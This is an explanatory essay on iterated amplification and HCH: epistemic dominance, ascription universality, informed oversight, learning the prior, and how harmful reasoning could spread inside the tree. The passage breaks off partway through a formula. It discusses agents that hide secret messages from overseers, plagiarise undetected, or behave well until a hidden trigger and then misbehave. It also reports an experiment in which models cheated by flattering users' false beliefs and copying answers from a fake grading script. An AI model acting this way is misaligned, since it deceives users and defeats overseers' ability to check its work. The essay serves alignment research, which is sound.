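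They also prove that both conditions are equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A single measure isn't enough. Suppose you give a claim a probability of 20%, and you know the expert gives it 100% if it is true and 40% if it is false. The expert's mean squared error is 0.128 and yours is 0.16. Yet you still think the probability is 20%, even though you know the expert will say at least 40%. If the expert could spend 30p of your money on a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true, the expert would always buy it, and you would lose 10p on average.

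Total Trust also tolerates some overconfidence when you defer to an expert only about certain questions. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, and a claim is true in the first two and false in the others. The expert recognises the first and last cases, but can't tell the middle two apart and gives the claim 60% in both. On hearing 60%, you would give the claim 50%, so Reflection fails for this claim. But you would still do better on any bet about the claim by letting the expert decide, because the expert recognises the other two cases. An HCH with this slight flaw would fail Christiano's equation, although you would be better off using it.

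Total Trust does not involve a rival set of beliefs. An observer who has heard nothing would let Ben, who sees the 80% signal, decide whether to buy tickets on X. Suppose the observer then hears that Ann's probability is 0.7, and can buy a ticket for 30p that pays £1 if X is 1. Buying it outright earns 40p on average. Leaving the decision to Ben earns only 37.4p, because he refuses whenever his signal is 0, even though the ticket is then still worth about 37p. A less strict version of dominance could require that the observer still prefer E₁'s decisions after hearing from E₂. Cleo would pass this test and Ben would fail, as under Christiano's definition, but a good adviser who was slightly overconfident or unsure of its own opinions could also pass.

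### Estimates that cannot predict their own errors

Standard probability theory is little help in describing the beliefs of someone who hasn't finished a calculation, because a perfect Bayesian would already know the answer, such as whether 113327 is prime. But many of the beliefs HCH has to match are conclusions that C reached by calculating, so the definition must allow beliefs to change as a reasoner works something out. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) look for rules that such beliefs should follow.

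A heuristic estimator, G, is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate, G(Y | Π). In the paper's example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, G should treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and estimate 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given a proof that the first of these digits is 5, it should estimate 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and given proofs for all twenty, exactly 78.

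The basic principle is that G shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, since it could correct any error that it could predict. One version of this says that, if Π′ is a part of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Before reading the first proof, for example, G should estimate that its next estimate will be 90. A second version, called *error orthogonality*, says that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

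whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π. The first bracket is the error that remains after G has used all the arguments. The equation requires this error to be unrelated to any estimate based on only some of them.

Dominance has the same structure. We can rewrite Christiano's 2019 equation as the condition that the observer expects E₁'s error, X − E₁[X], to average zero given anything the observer might learn about E₁ and E₂. Cleo's information includes Ann's, so Ann's answer doesn't help anyone predict Cleo's error. Ben doesn't have Ann's information, and when she says 0.7, his probability is too low by 0.13 on average.

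The 2024 rules need no outside observer because G assesses itself, but this causes other problems. G could satisfy the first rule by recognising questions about its own later estimates and repeating its current estimate, even if it were not a sensible estimator in any other way. The rules are also hard to use in a search for G, because even the simplest case involves G's own code, which nobody has written yet.

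Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an objective alternative, which requires G's errors to average out over a large collection of similar problems. This would replace someone's trust with a statistical fact, roughly as a definition of dominance without an observer would require. But the result depends on which problems are in the collection, and they found no principled way to choose them.

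They also found that the objective rule can conflict with common sense. They tested it on the *permanent* of a square grid of numbers. To calculate it, we choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen numbers, do this for every possible choice, and add up the products. There are quick ways to estimate the permanent from the row totals, the column totals or the total of the whole grid, and a standard statistical method combines the three estimates so that the errors average out. But for a three-by-three grid with one 1 and eight zeros, the combined estimate is negative, even though a permanent can't be negative when none of the numbers are. A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the whole-grid estimate. This is never negative for grids without negative numbers, but its errors don't average out.

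Christiano and colleagues concluded that the objective rule wasn't an adequate substitute for the other two, and they had no replacement that satisfied them. They also didn't know what G should do with a cherry-picked argument, such as one that calculates only the positive terms of a sum.

Christiano and colleagues' other test case is about how hard it can be to combine information. Cleo could merge two signals with a line of arithmetic because their errors were independent. In this test case, each estimate adds up some of the terms in an enormous sum. The simplest accurate way to merge two of these estimates requires knowing how many terms they share, and counting these exactly is as hard as a class of counting problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Random sampling gives an approximate count, but the method they analysed can become extremely slow when the estimates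 are nearly the same. They conjecture that no efficient method can merge such estimates with perfect accuracy. So even if HCH understood everything C knew, combining it with what HCH already knew could take a lot of computation.

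## Universality: knowing everything a simpler computation knows

Dominance compares two particular sets of beliefs. An overseer needs a more general property, because it has to be better informed than whatever AI system it oversees, and nobody can list in advance what that system will learn. Christiano calls this property *ascription universality*, a deliberately awkward name meant to mark the definition as preliminary and keep simpler names free for better definitions.

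### Why no fixed system is enough

No single system can dominate every computation. Suppose A is HCH with a fixed budget, and C is a program that computes all of A's outputs and then a decimal digit of √2 that A's budget is too small to reach. A gives each possible digit a probability of 10%, while C outputs 7. An observer who sees both answers will believe C, so A doesn't dominate C. Giving A a bigger budget doesn't help, because a new C could run the bigger A and then do more work.

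Christiano therefore uses a family of systems, with one system, A[C], for each computation C. A[C] has more resources when C is more complex, but ideally it would be only slightly more powerful than C. Christiano compares this to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with only a modest slowdown. A[C] has a harder task than running C, though, because it must also put what C has worked out into words.

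### The definition in full

The definition in *Towards formalizing universality* starts with an observer and a language, such as English with compound terms of any length. It then has two parts:

- A[C] *epistemically dominates* C if the beliefs that A[C] states when asked dominate, from the observer's viewpoint, the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C.
- The family is *ascription universal* if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every computation C.

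This is harder to satisfy than it may look, even though A[C] could presumably use any of C's methods that the observer trusts and ignore the rest. Christiano explains why with the example of a C that learns to label photographs. C searches through simple programs until it finds one that predicts the labels well on a large set of labelled photographs, then runs the program it found on a new photograph. The observer may have no idea how that program works, but still expects it to be right because it was right so often before. The program may also have beliefs about details, for example that the photograph contains a curve typical of pictures of dogs. The observer has some reason to trust these beliefs as well, so A[C] has to know what they are and what follows from them.

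In most of the worrying cases, C searches for something that works and then uses it. Christiano considered limiting the definition to these cases, but the search can also happen inside a larger computation. In a big enough group of people, for example, some ideas spread better than others, and the ideas that survive may form a system with beliefs of its own. A universal system should dominate those beliefs too.

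Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* summarises the idea differently, calling a system ascription universal if its explicit beliefs give us as much information as any other beliefs we could ascribe to it. This compares a system only with itself, so it measures honesty and not how much the system knows. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* (2019) gives the example of a streetlight that comes on automatically in the dark. When it is on, its explicit belief is that it's dark outside, and we can't find any more informative belief in it. The streetlight therefore passes Hubinger's test, although it would be useless as an overseer. It fails Christiano's test because anyone who knows when the next train leaves knows something the streetlight doesn't.

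Christiano nevertheless told Hubinger that the honesty version was probably better in the long run, though harder to use in the existing arguments. He expected the right definition to work both for overseeing other systems and for keeping HCH itself safe. The two versions may also be complementary. If C is honest in Hubinger's sense, an overseer that understands C's output already has everything useful we could find in C, which should make C much easier to dominate.

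### Perfect search and real training

In Christiano's idealised case, A[C] depends only on C's complexity, so the same system has to dominate every computation of that complexity. In his practical case, A[C] can also examine C and use it as a hint.

The idealised system, A[C], has to match every justified conclusion of very different computations at once. Shah's example is the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. One program might approach it by using fixed-point theorems, another by studying neural networks, and a third by predicting how democratic institutions will respond.

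This may be possible because the idealised systems include perfect optimisation, which finds the most useful program or argument without using any of the budget. As Shah explains, A[C] might then need only about as much computation as the program whose conclusions matter most, as long as it can present those conclusions properly. It isn't clear that A[C] can do this when it has to find the conclusions among simulated atoms and put them into plain English, as in the simulation of Alice and Bob.

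The table lists the systems that Christiano considers.

| System | Idealised version | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Perfect debaters argue for a length of time that depends on C's complexity | Debaters train together with C and can refer to individual training examples |
| max-HCH | A perfect optimiser works with a budget that depends on C's complexity | The optimiser trains together with C, and the person judging can look up training examples |
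| HCH | HCH receives the best possible piece of advice | HCH uses interpretability tools to find out what C is thinking and how this relates to C's training data |

For debate, the hope is that n rounds are enough to dominate a fast computation with n − 1 rounds of *alternation*. A chess player alternates when asking whether there is a move that works whatever the opponent replies. Each switch between "there is a move" and "whatever the opponent replies" makes the question harder, and an extra round of debate would allow for the added difficulty.

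In the practical version, the debaters could share C's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the intermediate values the network calculates from those weights) throughout training. A debater would then have direct access to whatever C was using to reach its answers.

Christiano doesn't expect any practical version to be universal unless the idealised version is. He also thinks that none of the practical versions is plausibly universal without some additional mechanism. The open questions are whether a procedure would be universal if the optimisation were perfect, and whether shared weights or interpretability tools can substitute well enough for perfect optimisation. Christiano preferred to study the idealised case first, to understand what universality needs without worrying about algorithms.

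When a commenter asked how much simpler than A[C] the computation has to be, Christiano gave two targets:

- max-HCH with a budget of kn should dominate max-HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1.
- HCH with advice and a budget of kn should dominate HCH with no advice and a budget of n.

It is important that k is a constant. If k is 3, an overseer needs three times the budget of the system it oversees, however large that system is. If the overseer instead needed n², overseeing a system with a budget of a million would take a budget of a trillion, and the ratio would get worse as systems grew.

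Even a constant factor can compound if overseers need overseers of their own. Ten levels of oversight multiply the budget by about 59,000 if k is 3, but only by 2.6 if k is 1.1. Christiano would like A[A[C]], the system that dominates the overseer, to be not much larger than A[C].

### The best possible advice

One of the idealised systems uses HCH to carry out two functions. Info(a, Q) scores a piece of text a as advice on a question Q, and Answer(Q, a) gives an answer to Q with the help of a. Then

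A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a*),

where a* is the text with the highest Info score, out of all texts about as long as a description of C.

For example, let Q be whether 113321 is composite. The text "13 × 8717" should get a high score, because it settles the question and HCH can check it with one multiplication. HCH could also find the factors of such a small number without help. For RSA-2048 it would have to try far too many possibilities, but the factors would still be short and easy to check. The advice could also be a program for HCH to study. A text as long as C's description has room for C itself, or perhaps for a shorter program that C would take a long time to find.

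Nobody could carry out this search by trying every text. If C's description takes 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ texts of that length. The construction shows what HCH could know if it had unlimited computation for the search, and developers would have to replace the search with something a trained model can do.

A perfect search also finds the highest-scoring text whether it scores well because it is unusually helpful or because it confuses or manipulates the people who score it. Christiano doesn't expect any of the idealised systems to be universal if there are no limits on what the people in them can read, because arbitrarily complex inputs are likely to make people behave badly.

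Christiano would instead limit each person to a set of inputs small enough that they behave reasonably on all of them, but varied enough that the tree as a whole can still do any kind of reasoning. If nobody sees more than 20 bits at a time, each person has only about a million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. With pointers, a group could still work through a long text in tiny pieces, but it isn't obvious that people could do all the reasoning they need this way. The limit is also why he needs the impoverished perspective described earlier.

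Testing each person separately might not be enough either. A strange question might make the whole tree behave badly even if everyone in it sees only ordinary inputs, so Christiano thinks the system may need further security measures.

### Overseeing an agent that knows something you don't

The clearest use for universality is in a problem called *informed oversight*. An overseer rewards an agent for its actions and wants the reward to reflect how good each action is. Being smarter than the agent isn't enough, because the agent may still think of something the overseer doesn't.

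*Informed oversight*, a page on Arbital, gives an example with Sudoku. The agent solves a puzzle that has several solutions and shows the overseer only part of its solution. The overseer is better at Sudoku and can find solutions of its own, but most don't match the agent's entries, so it can't tell whether those entries belong to any full solution. In another example, the agent produces pictures of cats, which are good only if they contain no secret messages. If the overseer can't detect such messages, it has to give every picture the same score, and the agent has no reason to leave the messages out.

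The Sudoku problem is easier to fix because the agent can prove that its entries are good by showing the rest of its solution, and the overseer can reward it for doing so. A short proof can show that a picture contains a secret message, but not that it contains none, and the agent has no reason to offer evidence against its own work. A commenter on the page pointed out that giving the agent credit for useful information creates a new problem. If the credit is part of the agent's reward, the agent will choose actions about which there is a lot to reveal.

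Christiano gives the example of an agent that has to write an original story but copies one from an obscure book. Even if the overseer is a better critic than the agent, it may not notice the plagiarism, because it would have to search every book while the agent had to open only one. But the agent knows where the story came from, so an overseer that dominates the agent knows this too and can give the story a low reward.

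To make this argument more precise, let U(a) be how good action a really is, on some bounded scale, and let the reward for a be the overseer's expectation of U(a).

1. The agent chooses action a₁ over action a₂. Assume that it always chooses the action with the higher reward.
2. The overseer therefore expects U(a₁) − U(a₂) to be positive.
3. The overseer dominates the agent from our viewpoint. So whatever we have learned about the two of them, our own expectation of U(a₁) − U(a₂) has to match the overseer's.
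4. We therefore also expect a₁ to be the better action.

An ordinary overseer fails at step 3. Suppose it would give the copied story 8 out of 10 and the agent's own story 6, when the copied one is worth 0. The agent therefore hands in the copied story. If we learn that the agent knows this story is a copy, we expect the story to be worth 0, while the overseer still expects 8. An overseer that dominated the agent would give the copied story 0, so the agent would do better to hand in its own.

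Without dominance, the agent's choice of a₁ could itself be evidence against a₁, because an agent that looks for highly rewarded actions tends to find ones that the overseer overrates. Dominance rules this out because it requires that we would still trust the overseer after learning what the agent chose and why.

The overseer needs to know the facts the agent knows, but it doesn't need to understand everything the agent does. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Using it is much easier than working out a good line by hand, but the fitted line probably doesn't know anything you don't. Oversight could also be practical even if the overseer needs much more computation than the agent. If it needs ten times as much but scores only one action in a hundred, it adds about 10% to the computation required. The agent would then have to learn well from infrequent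 rewards.

### Behaviour in new situations

The argument assumes that the agent always chooses the action with the higher reward. That may stop being true after training, when the agent meets new situations and no overseer is there to reward it.

Christiano illustrates this with RSA-2048, the number from the discussion of obfuscated arguments. Suppose an agent behaves well until it sees the number's factors, and then behaves badly. Nobody can show it the factors during training, so all its actions are good and the overseer is right to reward them. Even a universal overseer, which knows what the agent knows now, may not notice anything wrong, because the agent may not yet "know" that it will betray anyone.

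Developers could train a second model, called an *adversary*, to look for inputs that make the agent behave badly, and then train the agent not to behave badly on them. But even an adversary that understood this agent perfectly couldn't write down the bad input without factoring RSA-2048. Christiano suggests letting the adversary describe the situation instead, as "the agent sees that someone has factored RSA-2048". Developers would then need a rule for which descriptions to allow, because if the adversary could describe a world in which the agent kills everyone, no agent could behave acceptably in it.

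It may also be unclear whether a described situation can happen. For example, an agent could wait to misbehave until it sees a text that a certain scrambling function turns into a string of zeros. Mathematicians strongly suspect that such texts exist but haven't proved it, so the adversary couldn't show that the agent would ever misbehave.

Universality could still help here, since an adversary that knows what the agent knows has a better chance of finding conditions like these. Shah thought this made the approach more promising, because the adversary, unlike human researchers, can become more capable along with the agent. But he thought a guarantee would be hard to get, because the adversary would have to find every weakness.

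### Planning with a learned model

Christiano also applies universality to *model-based planning*, in which a system learns a model of the world and a separate measure of how good each outcome is, then searches for a plan that should turn out well. Some of the models it considers might predict well only in order to mislead it later. If such a model has aims of its own, it knows what they are, so a universal HCH would know them too and could reject the model. HCH could also supply a better prior than any the malicious models use, so that their predictions would be worse than those of HCH as a whole and they would have little influence. Measuring how good an outcome is can also be difficult. If the model is a detailed simulation of physics, something has to find the people in it and work out how happy they are. HCH can do this only if it knows the relevant facts the model knows, so universality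 is necessary. Whether it is also sufficient depends on whether we can say that the simulation itself "knows" the people are happy.

### An unfinished definition

Shimi, who wrote an explanation of universality in 2020, thinks the main contribution of Christiano's post is the problem it poses. Researchers have some intuitions about what it would mean to understand a computation completely, and they need to find a definition that captures them. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, was already a precise statement that someone had to prove. Shimi regards ascription universality as a partial answer, because nobody has defined a reasonable ascription and the definition depends on who is observing.

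On this view, a flaw in the definition doesn't count much against the underlying idea, which could still be useful. An overseer that understood why a competing system worked could use the same strategy and perform as well. Universality would also give interpretability researchers a definite property to check, namely whether an overseer knows everything known by the system it oversees.

The dependence on an observer bothered Shimi at first, because it seemed to mean that a risk doesn't matter if people can't see it. Hubinger pointed out that the condition is much stronger than that, because it covers any finite amount of information we could learn about the two systems' beliefs. No amount of research into those beliefs would lead us to expect the risk.

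Shah has a different worry, that a perfect search for the most convincing argument may find one that is convincing for bad reasons. The definition doesn't rule this out. It requires us to trust A[C]'s answers, and we might do so because of arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Shah believes the hope is to prevent this by limiting what people read and by having HCH check its own work for harmful reasoning.

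The definition gives some protection. An observer who knows that half of all convincing arguments are wrong won't adopt the conclusion of every convincing argument, so a system that relied on such arguments wouldn't count as universal from that observer's viewpoint. This protection can fail if the observer overestimates how reliable convincing arguments are.

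## Whether HCH can keep up with systems that learn from data

The systems HCH has to compete with have usually learned from more data than anyone could read in a lifetime, whereas HCH starts with what one person knows. *Epistemic competitiveness*, the practical side of universality, means being at least as well informed as an unconstrained system that uses similar resources. *Towards formalizing universality* raises the possibility of "kinds of reasoning that work but which humans fundamentally can't understand", but HCH can also fall behind by knowing fewer facts.

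Christiano gave Filan the example of the height of the Eiffel Tower. People can't work out the height just by dividing the question into smaller ones. Somebody has to measure the tower, read about it, or perhaps simulate the Earth from its beginning. A network trained on web pages learns the height, along with a huge number of other facts, as training adjusts its weights.

HCH could divide up the learning instead, with copies reading all the training data and drawing their own conclusions. This works for the ideal tree but not so well for iterated amplification, where the current model has to answer the subquestions. A network that has learned the tower's height doesn't necessarily know how to find a height in an encyclopedia article. Current models can do that, but repeating everything that training did with billions of pages is much harder.

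### What a predictor knows and a person would not say

The versions of HCH that developers could build can't do better than the algorithms inside them. When Christiano defined HCH in 2016, he said he didn't know whether they would do as well. His intuition was that max-HCH could probably match its optimiser, but that HCHᴾ, which predicts a person's answers, would probably fall short of its predictor. He expected the market version to fall short too.

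A weather forecast illustrates one likely reason. Suppose P has learned from millions of satellite images that a faint cloud pattern comes before fog. If we ask P for tomorrow's weather, it predicts fog. HCHᴾ has to predict what a forecaster would say with HCHᴾ's help, and no forecaster has heard of the pattern, so it predicts a clear morning. Consulting further copies doesn't help, because each reply is also a prediction of what a forecaster would say. In max-HCH, the optimiser can answer "fog", as long as the person judging can see that such forecasts usually come true.

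Christiano also saw a conflict between capability and safety. A guarded person who rejects unfamiliar suggestions makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect what that person wants.

The forecaster lacks a fact that could be stated in one sentence, but skills are harder to pass on. Christiano's example is an image classifier that has learned that a certain kind of curve often belongs to a book. Someone could describe the curve in words, but the description would be much longer than the network's representation, and a classifier relies on many such details at once.

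In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu discusses the extreme case of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who recorded nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in flashes of insight. A friend once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right. The answer is house 204 in a street of 288, with a total of 20,706 on each side. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction (an expression with fractions nested inside fractions) that solved the whole class of such problems. He explained that he had known the answer must be a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and then it came to his mind.

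HCH could find house 204 without this insight, because its members could try all 451 possible streets. It could also check Ramanujan's other results without the insight, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. But Zhu sees no reason to think that reasoning in explicit verbal steps could have produced those results. If such reasoning couldn't have, HCH might fail to dominate an AI theorem prover that worked as Ramanujan did.

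One commenter guessed that HCH would have to work out how the theorem prover operates and then reason in the same way. Understanding an opaque algorithm might require new mathematical theory, and the budget this needs could grow much faster than the prover's own. If so, an overseer would need more than a constant multiple of the other system's budget, which Christiano had hoped would be enough. Another commenter suggested that, for some purposes, HCH could reject any computation it couldn't understand within that multiple. This is more cautious, but it gives up whatever the rejected computations could do.

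HCH can therefore be uncompetitive because it needs too much computation, even when it would eventually get the right answer. Distillation avoids the many calls needed for each answer, but it can't add knowledge or skill that the tree never had.

### Inaccessible information

A competitor might also use information that a question-answering system would never include in its answers, even if the system contained it. In 2020 Christiano called this *inaccessible information*. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Developers can check its predictions by waiting to hear what she says. To predict well, the model may represent her thoughts in detail, but developers can't check a claim about those thoughts.

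Christiano informally defines information as accessible if developers can check it using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that provides what they can check would provide it too. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month correctly, because the same physics applies. Alice's thoughts are a harder case, because the model would need extra machinery to turn its internal picture into words.

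Developers could try to train this machinery by rewarding answers about Alice's thoughts that are plausible and consistent. A model can earn that reward either by describing her thoughts honestly or by giving the answer that the person scoring it would most readily believe. Once the model understands people and its own training well enough, the second policy scores at least as well as the first, and it may be easier to learn.

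Honesty may not take less computation than strategic behaviour. A strategic model must work out the truth and then decide what to say, but a commenter pointed out that an honest model also has to decide which true statements to make, how precisely, and with what explanation. Another commenter doubted that there is always a single fact about what Alice is "really" thinking. If there isn't, some of the missing information may not exist.

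To show why this matters for competition, Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. It would use up its customers' goodwill and let its code become unmaintainable, because the tests don't measure goodwill or maintainability. People who could ask their AI systems only about accessible quantities would have the same disadvantage against systems that used all the information they had. Good long-term outcomes for people require "this plan leads to human flourishing" to be accessible, while a dangerous system needs only some ambitious goal, such as making paperclips, to be accessible.

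Christiano concluded that amplification and debate probably couldn't scale up on their own, because they would eventually miss some knowledge of this kind. A month later he was more optimistic, having thought of a way to change how the system learns.

### Learning the prior

The proposal starts from the fact that training data rarely settle what to do in new cases. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses a game in which players see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and guess which others belong with them. Suppose the examples are 2 and 8. The rule might be "powers of 2", which allows 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, or "from 2 to 8", which allows seven numbers. If each example is drawn at random from the allowed numbers, the likelihood is 1/36 under the first rule and 1/49 under the second, so the data hardly favour either. Whether a player then accepts 64 or 5 depends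 almost entirely on their prior.

A neural network's prior depends on details of its training, such as which solutions the learning algorithm finds most easily. Christiano wanted to replace it with a person's prior, and called the method *learning the prior*. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). It uses a set of questions with known answers, D, and a set of new questions, D*, which may be quite different. The method searches for a text, z, that would help people answer both:

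1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and a model learns to imitate their judgments.
2. People look at one question x from D at a time, assume that z is true, and say how likely each answer y is. Another model learns to imitate this too.
3. A search algorithm uses both models to find the text with the highest value of log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum covers every question and answer in D. As the search reaches new texts, people judge some of them and the models train again.
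4. People use the best text, z*, to answer a random sample from D*. A final model learns from their answers and deals with the rest of D*.

The search fits z to the data, so nobody has to read all of D. People decide only how plausible z is and what it implies about one question at a time.

Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky happens to be on snow. Suppose D contains ten huskies on snow and ten other dogs on grass, and the search considers two texts. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other says a photo shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white.

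The description of the dog is a little vague, so people who use it give the correct label a probability of 95% for each photo, compared with 99% when they use the snow rule. The likelihoods are 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 and 0.99²⁰ = 0.82. Suppose people give the description a prior of 1/100 and the snow rule a prior of 1/100,000, since they know that breed names don't refer to backgrounds. A plain network's training might favour the snow rule instead, as if its priors were 1/1,000 and 1/10, because whiteness is easier to detect than the shape of a dog. The table adds the base-2 logarithms.

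| Text | Fit to the 20 photos | Score with people's prior | Score with the network's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluffy, wolf-like dog | −1.5 | −6.6 − 1.5 = **−8.1** | −10.0 − 1.5 = −11.4 |
| White lower half | −0.3 | −16.6 − 0.3 = −16.9 | −3.3 − 0.3 = **−3.6** |

Both learners do well on photos like those in D. But if D* contains a husky on grass and a greyhound on snow, the plain network classifies the greyhound as a husky and the husky as something else. People who have read the description of the dog classify both photos correctly.

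The human prior helps only if z is good enough. In this example, the snow rule fits each photo slightly better, and the advantage adds up, so with 168 or more photos of the same kind, the snow rule would win even with the human prior. The search would have to find a more precise description of huskies to prevent this.

A z can also include uncertain estimates, such as that a disease's reproduction number is somewhere between 2 and 3. The prior term then measures how far z departs from what people believed beforehand. Barnes explains that, with the right measure, the method gives the same result as a correct Bayesian update on all of D.

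Step 4 still uses an ordinary network, with whatever strange prior it has. Christiano argues that the prior matters much less when the training questions are a random sample of the ones the network will face. However, a random sample guarantees only good average behaviour. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer to one in 10,000 questions on average. It has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 training questions without a disastrous answer, and a 63% chance of giving at least one over the next 10,000 questions. Christiano agrees that developers would need another method to deal with such rare failures.

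### What z would have to contain

Even if every step worked, people using z might do worse than someone who had spent years practising on D. They might also do worse than a network trained directly on D, in which case the method would not be competitive. To improve on this, Christiano would use amplification or debate to judge z and its implications. z could then be as large as a library, and debaters would cite short passages from it. Barnes discussed with Filan (2021) how imitative generalisation could also add to debate.

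The library might still be too long to write down. Christiano first suggested a model that produces any requested part of it, such as the millionth word. A simple list of words would probably be unworkable, so he preferred a structure in which each complicated object leads to slightly simpler ones, until people reach something they can read. He also told Filan that the method has serious problems if z has to be ordinary text. A network could contain a simulation with a billion numbers, and searching for a manual that states them all is much harder than adjusting a billion weights. As with the simulation of Alice and Bob, a person with the manual would still need a bridging hypothesis that connects the atoms to the people.

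Barnes suggests making z a neural network with written annotations, such as "neuron 327 detects dogs' ears". This is easier to use than text alone. A blind person labelling the photos from text would have to calculate edges and shapes from lists of pixels, but with annotated detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats, they could use the detectors' outputs without following the calculations inside.

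The annotations might be wrong, since calling the snow detector a "husky detector" would fit D just as well. People would have to notice from the network's structure that the detector responds only to snow, not to the ears or coat, and give the z with the wrong label a low prior. It's unclear what annotations would let them do this in a large network.

This version is close to *microscope AI*, a proposal to train a network, extract what it has learned with interpretability tools, and let people use that knowledge without running the network. OpenAI researchers who built a collection of interpretability visualisations learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. That is encouraging, but people are unusually good at vision, and Barnes points out that it is much less clear how to convey what a network has learned about protein folding.

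Christiano later moved in the same direction, coming to expect that z would be about as large as the network's weights and would have to reflect their structure. He also worried that the problem of finding such a z might just be the original problem restated. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats the idea as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan for alignment.

### Judging a text that a search has chosen

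People may not have a usable prior over such large objects. One critic noted that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, which is a large part of why they need science. A z would contain many claims that interact in complicated ways, so people couldn't judge each claim separately and combine the results. Barnes would ask them only to compare two versions of z, which is easier. A defender added that people could adopt the network's prior if, with enough help, they thought it was better than their own, but this doesn't help them recognise when it is better.

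The critic also asked how this differed from training a model to make predictions and explain them, while penalising explanations that sound suspicious. Such a model could make its predictions in one way and explain them in another. In imitative generalisation, by contrast, the predictions come from people whose only guidance is z, so z has to contain the information that makes the predictions accurate.

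However, like the search for the best possible advice, this search may find a text z that manipulates people. They are supposed to trust z while using it, and only the prior term penalises z for being false or manipulative. If z is too large for people to read, that penalty depends on amplification or debate working well, so the obfuscated arguments described earlier could make a bad z look plausible.

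### Work in 2025 and 2026

Experiments support the premise that networks and people generalise differently. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people could use a new verb in passive sentences after encountering it in active ones, even without explicit evidence of its meaning. Language models did consistently worse on the passive sentences than on the active ones.

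Developers can also change a network's prior without searching for a z. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on artificial sequences drawn from a prior that the researchers designed. The sequences shared some statistical properties with ordinary text but contained none of it. After training, the model could learn to predict natural language from the context it was given. Developers cannot currently install a person's prior this way because they have no program that generates examples of everything the person thinks possible, in the right proportions.

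Others also search for text, but with different priors. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) study why prompts chosen with only a few examples often work on new ones. They argue that a prompt's *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a language model finds it, acts as a prior in favour of natural wording. They use this to derive limits on the error for new examples that remain informative when data are scarce. But a naturally worded sentence can still make an implausible claim, as "Huskies are the dogs on snow" does.

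The closest experiment to imitative generalisation may be *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues (updated June 2026). They improved a language model's performance by changing its written instructions, not its weights. One model attempted many tasks, another read the attempts and their scores and proposed better instructions, and the process repeated with the best ones.

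The experiments deliberately used flawed scoring rules that rewarded cheating, such as agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users. When the instructions led to frequent cheating, they usually described it in plain English. Removing the relevant instructions generally reduced cheating and improved performance on the real goal. Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, mentioned cheating less consistently in their reasoning.

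In two of the three settings, however, no instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. The gap narrowed when the optimiser was given examples from a model that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning. The remaining gap is consistent with some skills being hard to put into words, although a better search might also reduce it.

A commenter saw big similarities between this work and imitative generalisation, and knew of no earlier experiments on that method. But here a language model followed the instructions instead of a person, and the search didn't take into account how plausible people found them. The work therefore tested whether a readable text can contain what a system learns, but not whether a human prior makes the system generalise well.

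Some of the edited instructions still caused cheating after the explicit description was removed. In one setting, Biddulph and colleagues found that describing the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script made it copy answers from a fake script more often. In another, telling it to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make it support users' delusions. They think a careful human reader could probably spot such lines in a single page of instructions. A z the size of a library would contain far more text to check.

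## Harmful reasoning that arises inside HCH

Even if HCH never encounters a manipulative text through a search, the people in the tree can write one themselves. The person one level up reads each answer and decides what to pass on. After many levels, the tree as a whole may hold beliefs or pursue aims that none of its members started with.

In theory the tree can be any size. Shah uses the example of 10¹⁰⁰ people, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If each person asks ten subquestions, a tree that size is only about 100 levels deep. Something that only one person in 10⁵⁰ would write still appears about 10⁵⁰ times. Christiano's worry, as Shah explains it, is that selection among ideas on this scale should be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans.

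Harmful reasoning could arise inside HCH if ordinary habits of thought grow stronger as they pass from copy to copy, if a question leads a copy to stop answering in good faith, or if a copy fails at random. Christiano's main defence, a filter that checks HCH's work, handles random failures much better than the other two.

### How a message spreads

One critic imagines someone deep in the tree who ignores their subquestion and instead replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, and gives an argument. If the next person finds the argument compelling, they pass the message on. It may reach the top whether or not it is true.

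A simple model shows how little persuasion this takes. Suppose everyone asks ten subquestions, and anyone who gets a reply containing the message repeats it with probability s, independently for each reply. If a share q of the answers at one level contain the message, the share one level up is

1 − (1 − sq)¹⁰,

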